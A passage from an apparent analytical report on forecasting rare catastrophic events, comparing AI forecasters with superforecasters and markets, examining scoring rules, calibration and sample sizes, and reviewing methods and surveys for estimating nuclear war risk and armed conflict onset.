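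This method assumes that an edge over the market in 2024 counts the same as an equal edge in 2026. The assumption isn't quite right, because forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%. But when *The copier line* corrected for the mix of prices, the superforecasters' score changed by only 0.0006. The institute wrote that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time and that the results fit parity between AI and superforecasters better than an AI lead. It planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026.

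### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, charities and businesses. It loses business if clients decide AI forecasts are as good, but most of its objections are easy to check.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, which appeared eight days after the parity finding, objects that ForecastBench compares improving machines with a one-time set of forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and experiments in the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. The criticism of ForecastBench is fair, but FutureEval avoids the problem of old forecasts because its Pros forecast in the same season as the bots, and Metaculus combines their answers. *Not So Fast* cites Metaculus as reporting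 that the Pros had led every season "by a large margin". That description fits the second quarter of 2025, when Metaculus found a p-value of 0.00001 in the Pros' favour, but not spring 2026, when they led by 1.25 points.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute had argued that market questions test human-like skill better than dataset questions do, because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events. The institute's examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records can settle these questions, as Good Judgment points out, and neither question resembles a crisis between two governments.

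An earlier post, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes the company's Warren Hatch as saying that machines look backward when data are sparse and conditions are changing. The company offers little evidence for this. Language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but it concedes that the sample is small. A superforecaster cited in the post also argues that, with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by chance.

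Good Judgment's last objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. The company also cites a Financial Times backtest on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters stayed at 100% for a cut, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but it makes only about eight such decisions a year, so the test has few cases. The example is also a poor guide to rare events, because a forecaster who habitually gives one outcome 100%, and therefore every other outcome 0%, will eventually give 0% to something that happens.

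### The copier line

ForecastBench includes a market price in the prompt for each market question, so a forecaster can do well by repeating it. *The copier line* calculates that repeating the price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's published index, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always answers 50% scores 50. In August 2026, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

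The analysis tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI entries, and 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None scored significantly better after correcting for running 527 tests at once. The comparison is slightly harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due. According to the piece, forecasters were shown this price, but the prompt gave one from ten days earlier, which was less accurate by about 0.008 on the Brier score. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster who copied the older price.

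Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and each did beat it when tested alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017). *The copier line* argues that these two deserve a separate test because other people had named them weeks earlier. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi because the institute singled it out for leading the same leaderboard, largely on the same questions.

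In one experiment, the institute runs its own baseline models, which have no search tools, on identical questions with and without the market price. The price raised their score from 51.5, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time, to 68.1. Repeating the price would have earned them almost three points more. The superforecasters were also given the price on all 90 of their market questions, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. The objection that forecasters copy the price therefore applies to humans as well as models, and a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters will often agree.

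Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Suppose the price is 3% and the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who copies the price gets a Brier score of 0.0009, one who says 0% gets zero, and one who says 5% gets 0.0025. All three scores are at or near zero, which is a perfect score, so such questions barely distinguish careful forecasters from careless ones.

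This weakens the claim that market questions test judgment about novel events. In half the cases, traders had nearly settled the answer before the AI forecaster saw the question, and in the rest they had already supplied an estimate. A high score is evidence that a system can start from a market's estimate and keep or improve it, but a foreign ministry may need a forecast for a crisis that nobody is trading on. FutureEval is better evidence for that case because the standard Metaculus prompt doesn't include a market price, although a bot may find one when it searches.

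### How often events with a low forecast happen

Calibration studies test small probabilities more directly by counting how often events happen after a market or model has given them a low chance. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Overall, events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, but finer analysis found systematic over- and underestimates in areas the study calls highly consequential.

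Both findings can be true because an error in one field hardly affects an average over all fields. Of the 210,608 Kalshi contracts in Le's data, only 6,609 were political. A price of 75 cents corresponded to the event happening about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather, so the two errors ran in opposite directions and partly cancelled in the average.

Language models' results depend heavily on the information they get. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 Kalshi questions with no news or prices. Claude Opus 4.5, the best calibrated, made 36 forecasts below 10%. They averaged 5.4%, which implies about two events, but seven happened. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the chance of seven or more would have been about 0.3%. Qwen3-235B did much worse. Its 73 lowest forecasts averaged 3.9%, but 26 of those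 events happened.

Some of Nel's other figures may reflect a misunderstanding of the answer format. The prompt asked for a yes or no and then for the probability of yes. GPT-5.2 gave only one probability below 50%, even though 60% of the questions resolved no. It may have been giving its confidence in its own answer, so that a confident no was recorded as a confident yes. That mistake would mainly distort the high forecasts, so it doesn't account for the low ones.

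Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave models search results and market prices and found much better calibration than Nel did. Across 1,367 Kalshi events, the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies was about four percentage points for the strongest models and seven for the market. Events that OpenAI's o3, the best calibrated model, gave a probability below 10% almost never happened. The news and prices are a likely reason for the difference from Nel's results, but the questions also differed. In this set, 76% of the events were sports and 7% were politics.

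Both studies grouped all forecasts from 0% to 10% together. A model that assigns a 0.5% probability to events that happen 2% of the time has a calibration error of 1.5 points. An average error of four points would be a very good result in either study, but it is twice the 2% risk itself.

### What an error at 2% costs

When the true chance of an event is 2%, a forecast of 2% has the lowest possible expected Brier score, 0.0196. A forecast of f adds (f − 0.02)² to that. The table shows how much each forecast adds to the expected loss, compared with a forecast of 2%, under both the Brier and log scores.

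| Forecast when the truth is 2% | Extra Brier cost | Extra log cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0004 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.041 |
| 0.5% | 0.0002 | 0.013 |
| 5% | 0.0009 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 0.0064 | 0.051 |

If an event has a 2% chance of happening, always forecasting 0% raises the expected Brier score above that of a 2% forecast by one-sixteenth as much as always forecasting 10%. The increase is the square of the forecast's error in either direction, and a forecast here can be only two points too low but can easily be eight points too high.

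The gaps that decide rankings are much larger than the 0.0004 a system loses on average by always answering 0% to a 2% risk. Cassi led the superforecasters by 0.0047. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and Grok 4 scored 0.189. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models, which scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on up to 1,502 Polymarket questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025. Each of these gaps is more than ten times the loss from answering 0%, even if every question in the test concerns a 2% risk. If only one question in twenty does, the average loss falls to 0.00002, so a system could give every coup a 0% chance and still rank first.

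A user's action threshold is the probability above which a precaution is worth taking. A forecast of 0.5% instead of 2% misleads only users whose thresholds lie between the two, because everyone else would act the same way on either number. The Brier score barely registers this error because it is mathematically equivalent to an average over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, with equal weight on each, and those between 0.5% and 2% make up only 1.5% of the range. The log score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. This suits decisions about disasters, where people often take precautions against small risks.

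FutureEval uses a log score, so one surprise could change its standings. Suppose one of 99 questions asks about a coup, and the Pros say 2% and the bots 0.5%. If the coup happens, the bots lose 139 points to the Pros on that question, which lowers their average over all 99 by 1.4 points. That is more than the Pros' lead in spring 2026 and five times their lead in summer. If there is no coup, the bots' average rises by only 0.015 points. The near-draws of 2026 may therefore depend partly on which unlikely events occurred in those months.

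A log score penalizes understating a risk more heavily, but in this case it doesn't make the mistake easier to detect. Suppose that two forecasters answer 100 independent questions, each with a true chance of 2%. One says 2% every time and the other says 0.5%. The second forecaster understates every risk fourfold, but still wins under either score if fewer than two of the events happen, and there is a 40% chance of that.

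### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to every question in a set, and the true rate is 3%. The usual formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect the error is

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the stated rate and p₁ the true one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real error. With rates of 1% and 3%, n comes to about 290. With 0.1% and 0.3%, it is about 2,900. If the forecaster errs the other way, saying 3% when the truth is 1%, the number rises from 290 to about 440.

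With 290 questions at the higher rates or 2,900 at the lower ones, a tester would expect about nine events when the forecasts implied three. Almost all the evidence comes from the events that happen, so if events are ten times rarer, the tester needs ten times as many questions to collect the same number of them. The formula uses a normal approximation that is rough for such small counts, and an exact test would need somewhat more questions.

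Tournaments fall far short of these numbers. If each FutureEval season included ten shared questions about events with a 1% to 3% chance of happening, at three seasons a year it would take almost ten years to collect 290. For events with a 0.1% to 0.3% chance, it would take almost a century, and the systems being tested would be obsolete long before then. A tester can collect questions about coups faster by asking about every country every year, but there is no similar supply of cases for a nuclear exchange.

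Samples of geopolitical questions are already small enough to produce strange results. Only 34 of the later questions that Li and colleagues used were about geopolitics. On those, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best Brier score of the six models, 0.102, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 had the worst, 0.229. On all of the later questions together, their scores differed by only 0.009. Four or five confident mistakes by Opus 4.6 that Opus 4.1 avoided would be enough to produce the gap on the 34 questions, so the gap is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 is worse at forecasting geopolitics.

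### Linked crises

The sample sizes above are for independent questions, but questions about the same crisis are seldom independent. Whether a state will close its airspace, recall its ambassador and fire on its neighbour may all depend on one leader's decision. The formula for models with correlated errors also applies to linked questions. With ten questions per crisis and a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, 290 questions provide only as much information as about 78 independent ones, and the tester needs about 1,070 to match 290 independent questions.

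Links between observations can make a result much less certain than it first appears, even in a very large sample. In one analysis, Le tested whether prices on Polymarket were squeezed further towards 50% in large political trades than in small ones. The estimated difference in slope was 0.28, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.54, which excluded zero. When Le allowed for the links between trades in the same contract, the interval widened to between −0.31 and 1.12, which included zero. The 45.7 million political trades concerned only 14,389 contracts, and many of those contracts must have concerned the same elections. Similarly, the 72,136 yes-or-no contracts in Yang and colleagues' study came from only 1,367 events.

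Because crises are linked, a whole season of scores can also be misleading. In a calm year, nearly every question about war resolves no, and the forecaster who gives the lowest probabilities scores best. If a regional war breaks out, a dozen unlikely events may happen within a month, and the same forecaster scores very badly. One year's scores are therefore not good evidence about a forecaster, even if the tournament had many questions.

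### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows why evaluators should not judge forecasters only on the wars and coups that happened. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities when it is applied to every case. If evaluators keep only the cases that ended in disaster, a forecaster scores best by always predicting disaster.

Suppose 100 crises lead to two wars. An alarmist gives a 50% chance of war in every crisis. A skilled forecaster gives 20% to ten of them, including the two that end in war, and close to 0% to the other ninety. On the two wars alone, the alarmist's Brier score is 0.25 and the skilled forecaster's is 0.64, which is much worse. Over all 100 crises, the alarmist's score is still 0.25, but the skilled forecaster's is about 0.016.

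When people look at forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters who exaggerated the risk look better than those who gave honest small probabilities. Reviewing only the crises that passed without disaster is just as misleading, because it favours whoever said 0%.

An evaluator can avoid both problems by choosing cases using only information available beforehand. *The copier line* does this by sorting questions by their market price, which was known before the outcome. Lerch and colleagues discuss another remedy for quantities such as economic growth. The score still covers every case but gives extra weight to extreme values, so honest forecasts remain the best strategy. For a yes-or-no event, a proper score with extra weight on low thresholds, such as the log score, serves a similar purpose.

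The same problem arises when a company advertises that its system gave an invasion a 40% chance two weeks before it happened. A buyer needs to see all the other questions to which the system gave about 40%, whatever the outcome. If about two in five of those events happened, the 40% was an informative warning. If only one in fifty did, the system routinely overestimated the risk, and the invasion was one of the few cases in which the event happened.

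## Estimating the chance of an event that has never happened

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so nobody can check a forecast of nuclear use against the outcomes of similar forecasts. People and AI systems still estimate the probability by applying statistical rules to the years without nuclear use, multiplying the chances of the steps that would lead to it, or relying on expert judgment. Careful people using the same method can get estimates that differ a hundredfold.

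### Rules for a record of zero

Zero uses in 81 years doesn't justify a yearly estimate of 0%, which is the result of dividing uses by years. If the true chance were 0.5% a year, there would still be a 67% chance of going 81 years without a use.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found the best-known remedy in the eighteenth century. His method assumes that every year has the same unknown chance p of nuclear use, and that before looking at the record, a forecaster considers every p from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the forecaster weights each p by that amount. The weights add up to 1/(n + 1), and the values of p multiplied by their weights add up to 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). The average p is the second sum divided by the first, or 1/(n + 2). For 81 quiet years that is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. This equals the share of years with nuclear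 use after adding two imaginary years to the record, one with nuclear use and one without.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed different starting weights, which favour values of p near 0 and 1. They are equivalent to adding half an imaginary year with the event and half without it, so the estimate becomes 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year.

A third rule gives an upper bound, the yearly chance at which 81 quiet years would have had only a 5% probability. Solving (1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05 gives p = 3.6%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of years and gives 3.7%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some people used the rule of three in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of global catastrophes. The bound helps rule out high rates, but it is a poor best guess because it is the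 highest rate reasonably consistent with the record.

Eighty-one years without the event is too short a record to show which of these estimates is right. The chance of such a record is 38% if the yearly risk is 1.2%, 61% if it is 0.6%, and 92% if it is 0.1%. Lower rates always fit a record with no events better, and a rate of zero fits best. But the record is only 1.6 times as likely at 0.6% as at 1.2%, and it would take about 500 years without the event for that ratio to reach twenty. Laplace's and Jeffreys's estimates differ only because they add different numbers of imaginary years to the record.

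Compounding Laplace's 1.2% annual chance gives too high an estimate for longer periods. Over the next 81 years, it gives a 62% chance that the event will happen at least once. Laplace's rule itself gives 50%, because each further year without the event would lower the estimate for later years.

### What to count

All three rules treat 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, as no more dangerous than any other year. Their estimates also depend on where the record starts. Some participants in the XPT counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event, some counted them as two, and others excluded them because they considered the Second World War an exception. Adding 1945 makes the record one year with nuclear use out of 82, which doubles Laplace's estimate to 2/84, or 2.4%.

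A forecaster can also count crises instead of years. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) finds only a handful of crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was remotely plausible. The table below uses an assumed count of ten. Its last row counts three cases of direct fighting between nuclear states: the Soviet Union and China in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025.

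| Reference class | Cases without nuclear use | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 1945 | 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Nuclear crises | 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 26% |
| Direct fighting between nuclear states | 3 | 20% | 12.5% | 63% |

The first row gives a chance per year, while the others give a chance per crisis or per conflict. If Indian and Pakistani forces start fighting, a forecaster could defend either 8% or 20% as a starting point. The 20% is calculated from three real cases and two imaginary ones added by the rule, so it mostly reflects the rule.

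The number of crises is also open to dispute. Laplace's rule gives 14% per crisis if there were five and 4.5% if there were twenty. Spread over the 81 years, these become 0.9% and 1.1% a year, so the choice of count matters mainly during a crisis, when governments most want a forecast. AI forecasters face the same choice when they look up a base rate, and combining runs can hide it. If one run counts years and another counts crises, their average is neither a yearly probability nor a probability per crisis.

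Other forecasters in the XPT listed near misses, such as false alarms, and gave each one a chance of having ended in nuclear war. If there were ten near misses and each had a 10% chance, the expected number of wars since 1945 is one, which gives a yearly chance of 1.2%. If each had a 1% chance, the yearly chance is 0.12%. Historians can often establish that an alarm happened, but not how close it came to causing a war, and governments may still be keeping other near misses secret.

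A forecaster who treats every possibility as equally likely still has to choose how to divide them up. Peter and Josh, two commenters in an online debate about nuclear risk in Ukraine, point out that the estimate depends on this choice. If the only outcomes are a contained war and a large nuclear war, each gets 50%. If the contained war is split into five outcomes, by how far the fighting spreads, the chance of a large nuclear war falls to about 17%.

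### Breaking the event into steps

Forecasters can also split nuclear use into steps and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. After a border clash between two nuclear states, the steps might be that the fighting spreads, one side starts to lose badly, its leader puts nuclear forces on alert, the leader orders a strike, and officers carry out the order. Multiplying the five estimates gives the estimated chance that all five steps happen.

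If an event requires five steps, and each has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the event's chance is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. This method is attractive because forecasters have far more practice with probabilities like 30% than with ones like 0.24%. But small errors multiply. At 40% per step the product is 1.0%, and at 20% it is 0.03%. Few people can confidently tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance, yet that difference quadruples the result. Errors partly cancel if some estimates are too high and others too low. If each is off by a factor of 4/3 in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 4.2. However, a forecaster who is generally pessimistic about leaders will probably err in the same direction at every step.

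The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, tried this method with 36 experts and skilled forecasters at three workshops in 2024. Participants read one-page scenarios of crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each scenario started with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance of escalation from each threshold to the next. The thresholds were 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

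A participant who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance puts the chance of an attack on a US state at one in 100,000. At 1% per step, the chance is one in 10 billion. In one of the China scenarios, the participants' estimates for such an attack differed by twenty orders of magnitude, from about 9% to roughly one in a billion trillion. Carnegie Endowment researchers had hoped to learn which kinds of crisis were most dangerous, but the estimates varied so much that none of the comparisons came close to statistical significance.

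The three workshops gave similar averages for nuclear alerts, for which there are several historical cases. At each workshop, participants' estimates implied on average a 40% to 45% chance that an adversary's alert would come before the 100 further deaths, though individual participants disagreed sharply about which would come first.

### Missing paths and linked steps

A single chain gives the probability of only one path to the event, so the total is too low if the forecaster leaves out other paths. Suppose the five steps above come to 0.24%, but the forecaster has overlooked the possibility that a faulty radar warning leads straight to a launch. If that has a 0.5% chance, the total is about 0.74%, three times the first estimate.

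The workshops allowed for this by letting participants skip thresholds, which gave sixteen possible paths to an attack on a US state. If all sixteen were equally likely, each would account for about 6% of the total probability. On average, participants put 70% to 75% of it on a single path, but they disagreed about which one, and each scenario produced between five and eight different favourites. In one North Korean scenario, one participant was almost certain that an attack would come directly, with no steps in between, and another was certain that it would pass through every threshold, so at least one of them had all but ruled out the most likely path.

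The steps may also be linked. Suppose one leader in five is reckless and has a 90% chance of taking each of the five steps, while the others have a 15% chance. For a leader picked at random, each step on its own has a 30% chance, and multiplying the five chances gives 0.24%. The right answer is 0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.15⁵, or 11.8%, which is almost fifty times higher. A leader who has taken the first step is more likely to be reckless, so the correct conditional chances rise from 30% to 60%, 83%, 89% and 90%. Someone who estimates each step without assuming that all the earlier ones have happened will tend to miss this rise.

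Links between steps can also lower the risk, for example if the first nuclear explosion frightens both sides into stopping. In about two-thirds of cases, the workshop participants' estimates implied that a nuclear war was most likely to end after the adversary's first regional use of nuclear weapons and least likely to reach a US state.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Rules and chains can both produce very small numbers, but each such number depends on an argument that may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when an estimate is tiny, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the estimate itself. A risk report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

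P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the chance of nuclear use in some crisis is 0.1% if a particular argument is sound and 10% if it is flawed. If the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, the overall chance of nuclear use is 0.1% × 95% + 10% × 5%, or about 0.6%. That is six times the original 0.1% estimate, and five-sixths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful work goes wrong. A statistical model of retractions suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. A sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal had errors in about 11% of statistical results, though most were slips in rounding or copying. In 1954, weapons designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but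 it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the materials. A 5% chance of a flaw seems a modest estimate for an argument about what a leader will do under attack.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. A safety analysis for a particle accelerator needed about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The analysis did have a flaw, which researchers noticed only after the accelerator had run for five years. It used the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. This problem hardly affects estimates based on the 81 years without a nuclear strike, since many people would survive a single strike and could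 record it, but it is more serious for estimates of human extinction.

Allowing for mistakes in a very low estimate usually raises it. If a forecaster estimates a risk at 0.1%, the true risk can be at most 0.1 percentage points lower, and almost any other estimate the forecaster might fall back on is higher. This doesn't apply to an estimate of 40%, where a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is much lower.

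A harder objection to answer is that the fallback number, the risk if the argument is flawed, is itself a guess. In the table, only this number changes, while the 0.1% estimate and the 5% chance of a flaw stay the same.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 0.60% |
| 50% | 2.6% |

Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how probable the event is if the argument is wrong. A reasonable choice is the estimate the forecaster would have made without the argument. For a crisis, that could be the 8.3% that Laplace's rule gives with ten crises, which makes the total 0.5%. With five crises, the rule gives 14% and the total becomes 0.8%. The formula therefore reduces the effect of the reference class problem but doesn't remove it. It is most useful as a warning against taking 0.1% at face value.

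A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%, and the total in the original example falls from 0.6% to 0.12%. Running the same language model twice doesn't provide this independence, because both runs can share a false premise. The correction preserves the ranking of risks, unlike the fixed floors that some AI forecasters use. An argued risk of 0.01% becomes 0.51%, and one of 0.1% becomes 0.6%.

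### What people have estimated

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another, with money as a reward. Few changed their minds. Superforecasters gave a median chance of 4% that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the small group of nuclear experts gave 8%.

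In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. They surveyed 110 people with experience in nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters, who typically spent nine hours on two questionnaires. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. A sample of 401 members of the public gave 10%.

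The table gives these and earlier forecasts as yearly rates, using some conversions by Williams and colleagues. For comparison, Laplace's and Jeffreys's rules give 1.2% and 0.6% a year for any nuclear use in war.

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
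| 37 superforecasters, 2022 | A weapon kills over 1,000 people by 2030 | 4% | about 0.5% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Over 10 million die by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | Over 10 million die by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |

The 1997 forecasts and the 2022 forecast for a single deadly weapon are close to Jeffreys's estimate, perhaps only because the forecasters also started from the years without such an event. Two other rows are hard to reconcile. Superforecasters surveyed in 2022 put the chance of 800 million deaths at about 0.05% a year, and those surveyed in 2024 gave about the same rate for 10 million deaths. The two groups were different people, but the smaller disaster should be clearly more likely.

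The 2024 answers are also inconsistent with each other. The median expert gave a 1% chance of a deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test, by 2030, and 1.3% for an inadvertent one, in which a state fires because it wrongly believes it is under attack. At that rate, the chance of either by 2045 would be about 8%. Experts also thought that a deliberate detonation would raise the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 20%. Multiplying 8% by 20% gives 1.6%, about a third of the 5% they gave when asked directly. The same calculation for superforecasters gives about 0.15%, against a direct answer of 1%. Group medians don't have to obey the laws of probability exactly, and the experts may expect the danger to grow after 2030. Still, a gap this large suggests that the estimate depends heavily on whether forecasters are asked about the catastrophe itself or about the steps towards it.

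The fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters in 2024 is smaller than the disagreement within each group. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. In the XPT, the two groups gave almost the same probability that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030 (4.5% against 4%), although only four nuclear experts answered. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction differed sevenfold. The institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of war. At the Carnegie workshops, participants' areas of expertise were unrelated to how likely they thought escalation was.

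It isn't clear which group to believe. In the XPT, the people who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small group who often discuss forecasts together, so they may have predicted well because they already knew each other's views. Forecasters with good records on ordinary questions can also disagree about a war in progress. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of being killed by a Russian nuclear weapon in London during the following month. According to the Carnegie paper, their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%. That year another group of forecasters, in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, several times the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe that superforecasters estimated a few months later.

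### How the format changes the answer

How people are asked for a small probability can affect the estimate more than who they are. In a public survey connected with the XPT, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out this difference of six orders of magnitude. The two versions also gave different examples of everyday risks, which may have caused part of the difference. Someone answering in percentages may see 1% as the smallest normal answer, while "1 in 100" looks like a high risk next to the odds of being struck by lightning.

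An institute employee replied that the format probably affects experts and superforecasters less, since they have thought about the subject or are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect among the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If the format changed superforecasters' answers only tenfold, that would still be twice the gap between them and the experts in 2024.

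Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but tend to give them too much weight when asked to think about them. A survey about nuclear war asks people to think about such an event, so its answers may be too high. The institute planned to test whether people estimate a risk better when they compare it with a known one, such as lightning, and to test forecasters in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probability.

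### Estimates from language models

It takes little effort to put the same sort of question to language models, and their answers vary much less than people's. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Like a nuclear war between nuclear states, this has never happened. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question gave a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

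This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect human writing, including published polls. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates. They rose with the models' price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, but it is unclear whether this reflects a better assessment of the risk or different opinions absorbed from human writing.

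Panels of language models have also come fairly close to human experts on the risk of cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. As one would expect, the experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks an attacker's AI could perform, but the models' estimates sometimes fell. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from one expert panel's by about 13 percentage points and were mostly higher, but it ranked the tasks in the same order. Differences of this size may be tolerable when the answer is 40%, but they are far larger than any of the yearly nuclear risks above.

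Both studies measured how closely models' estimates matched people's estimates, not actual events. For nuclear war, a model can match the experts' 5% or the superforecasters' 1%, but not both, and either number may have been in its training data. Kauk suggests checking whether models give the same answers when developers leave published estimates out of that data. Without such a test, a model's estimate of nuclear risk can't count as independent evidence.

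## How well models predict the outbreak and escalation of armed conflict

Civil wars and coups, unlike nuclear wars, happen often enough for researchers to test forecasts of them. Statistical models are good at predicting that recent violence will resume and at ranking countries by long-term risk. They are much worse at predicting new violence in countries that have been at peace for years. Language models have added little in published tests, but those tests used older or small models and gave them little or no news.

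### A model with four inputs

The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force built one of the best-known early-warning models. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. That period contains about 7,500 country-years, so the base rate is 1.9% a year. Their definition of instability covers civil wars, genocides, government collapses and sharp turns away from democracy, including many coups.

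Because there were so few cases, the researchers used a method from medicine. For each of 117 onsets (the starts of episodes), they picked three stable countries from the same region and year, then compared all four countries as they were two years before the onset. Four inputs correctly classified about 80% of both the onsets and the stable cases: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. The riskiest regimes were partial democracies split into hostile, uncompromising factions. Their odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy. Adding income, ethnic diversity or oil exports didn't improve the forecasts, and neural networks did little better than the simple formula.

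The political scientist James Vreeland had objected that the model might partly be predicting violence from violence, because the coding of factions takes low-level violence into account. When Goldstone and colleagues added direct measures of protest and violence, the effect of regime type hardly changed, which is fairly good evidence against the objection.

The researchers also tested the model on the whole world from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they fitted it to earlier data, ranked all eligible countries by risk and flagged the top fifth. There were 21 onsets in 1,246 country-years. The model flagged 18 of them, along with 233 country-years that stayed stable.

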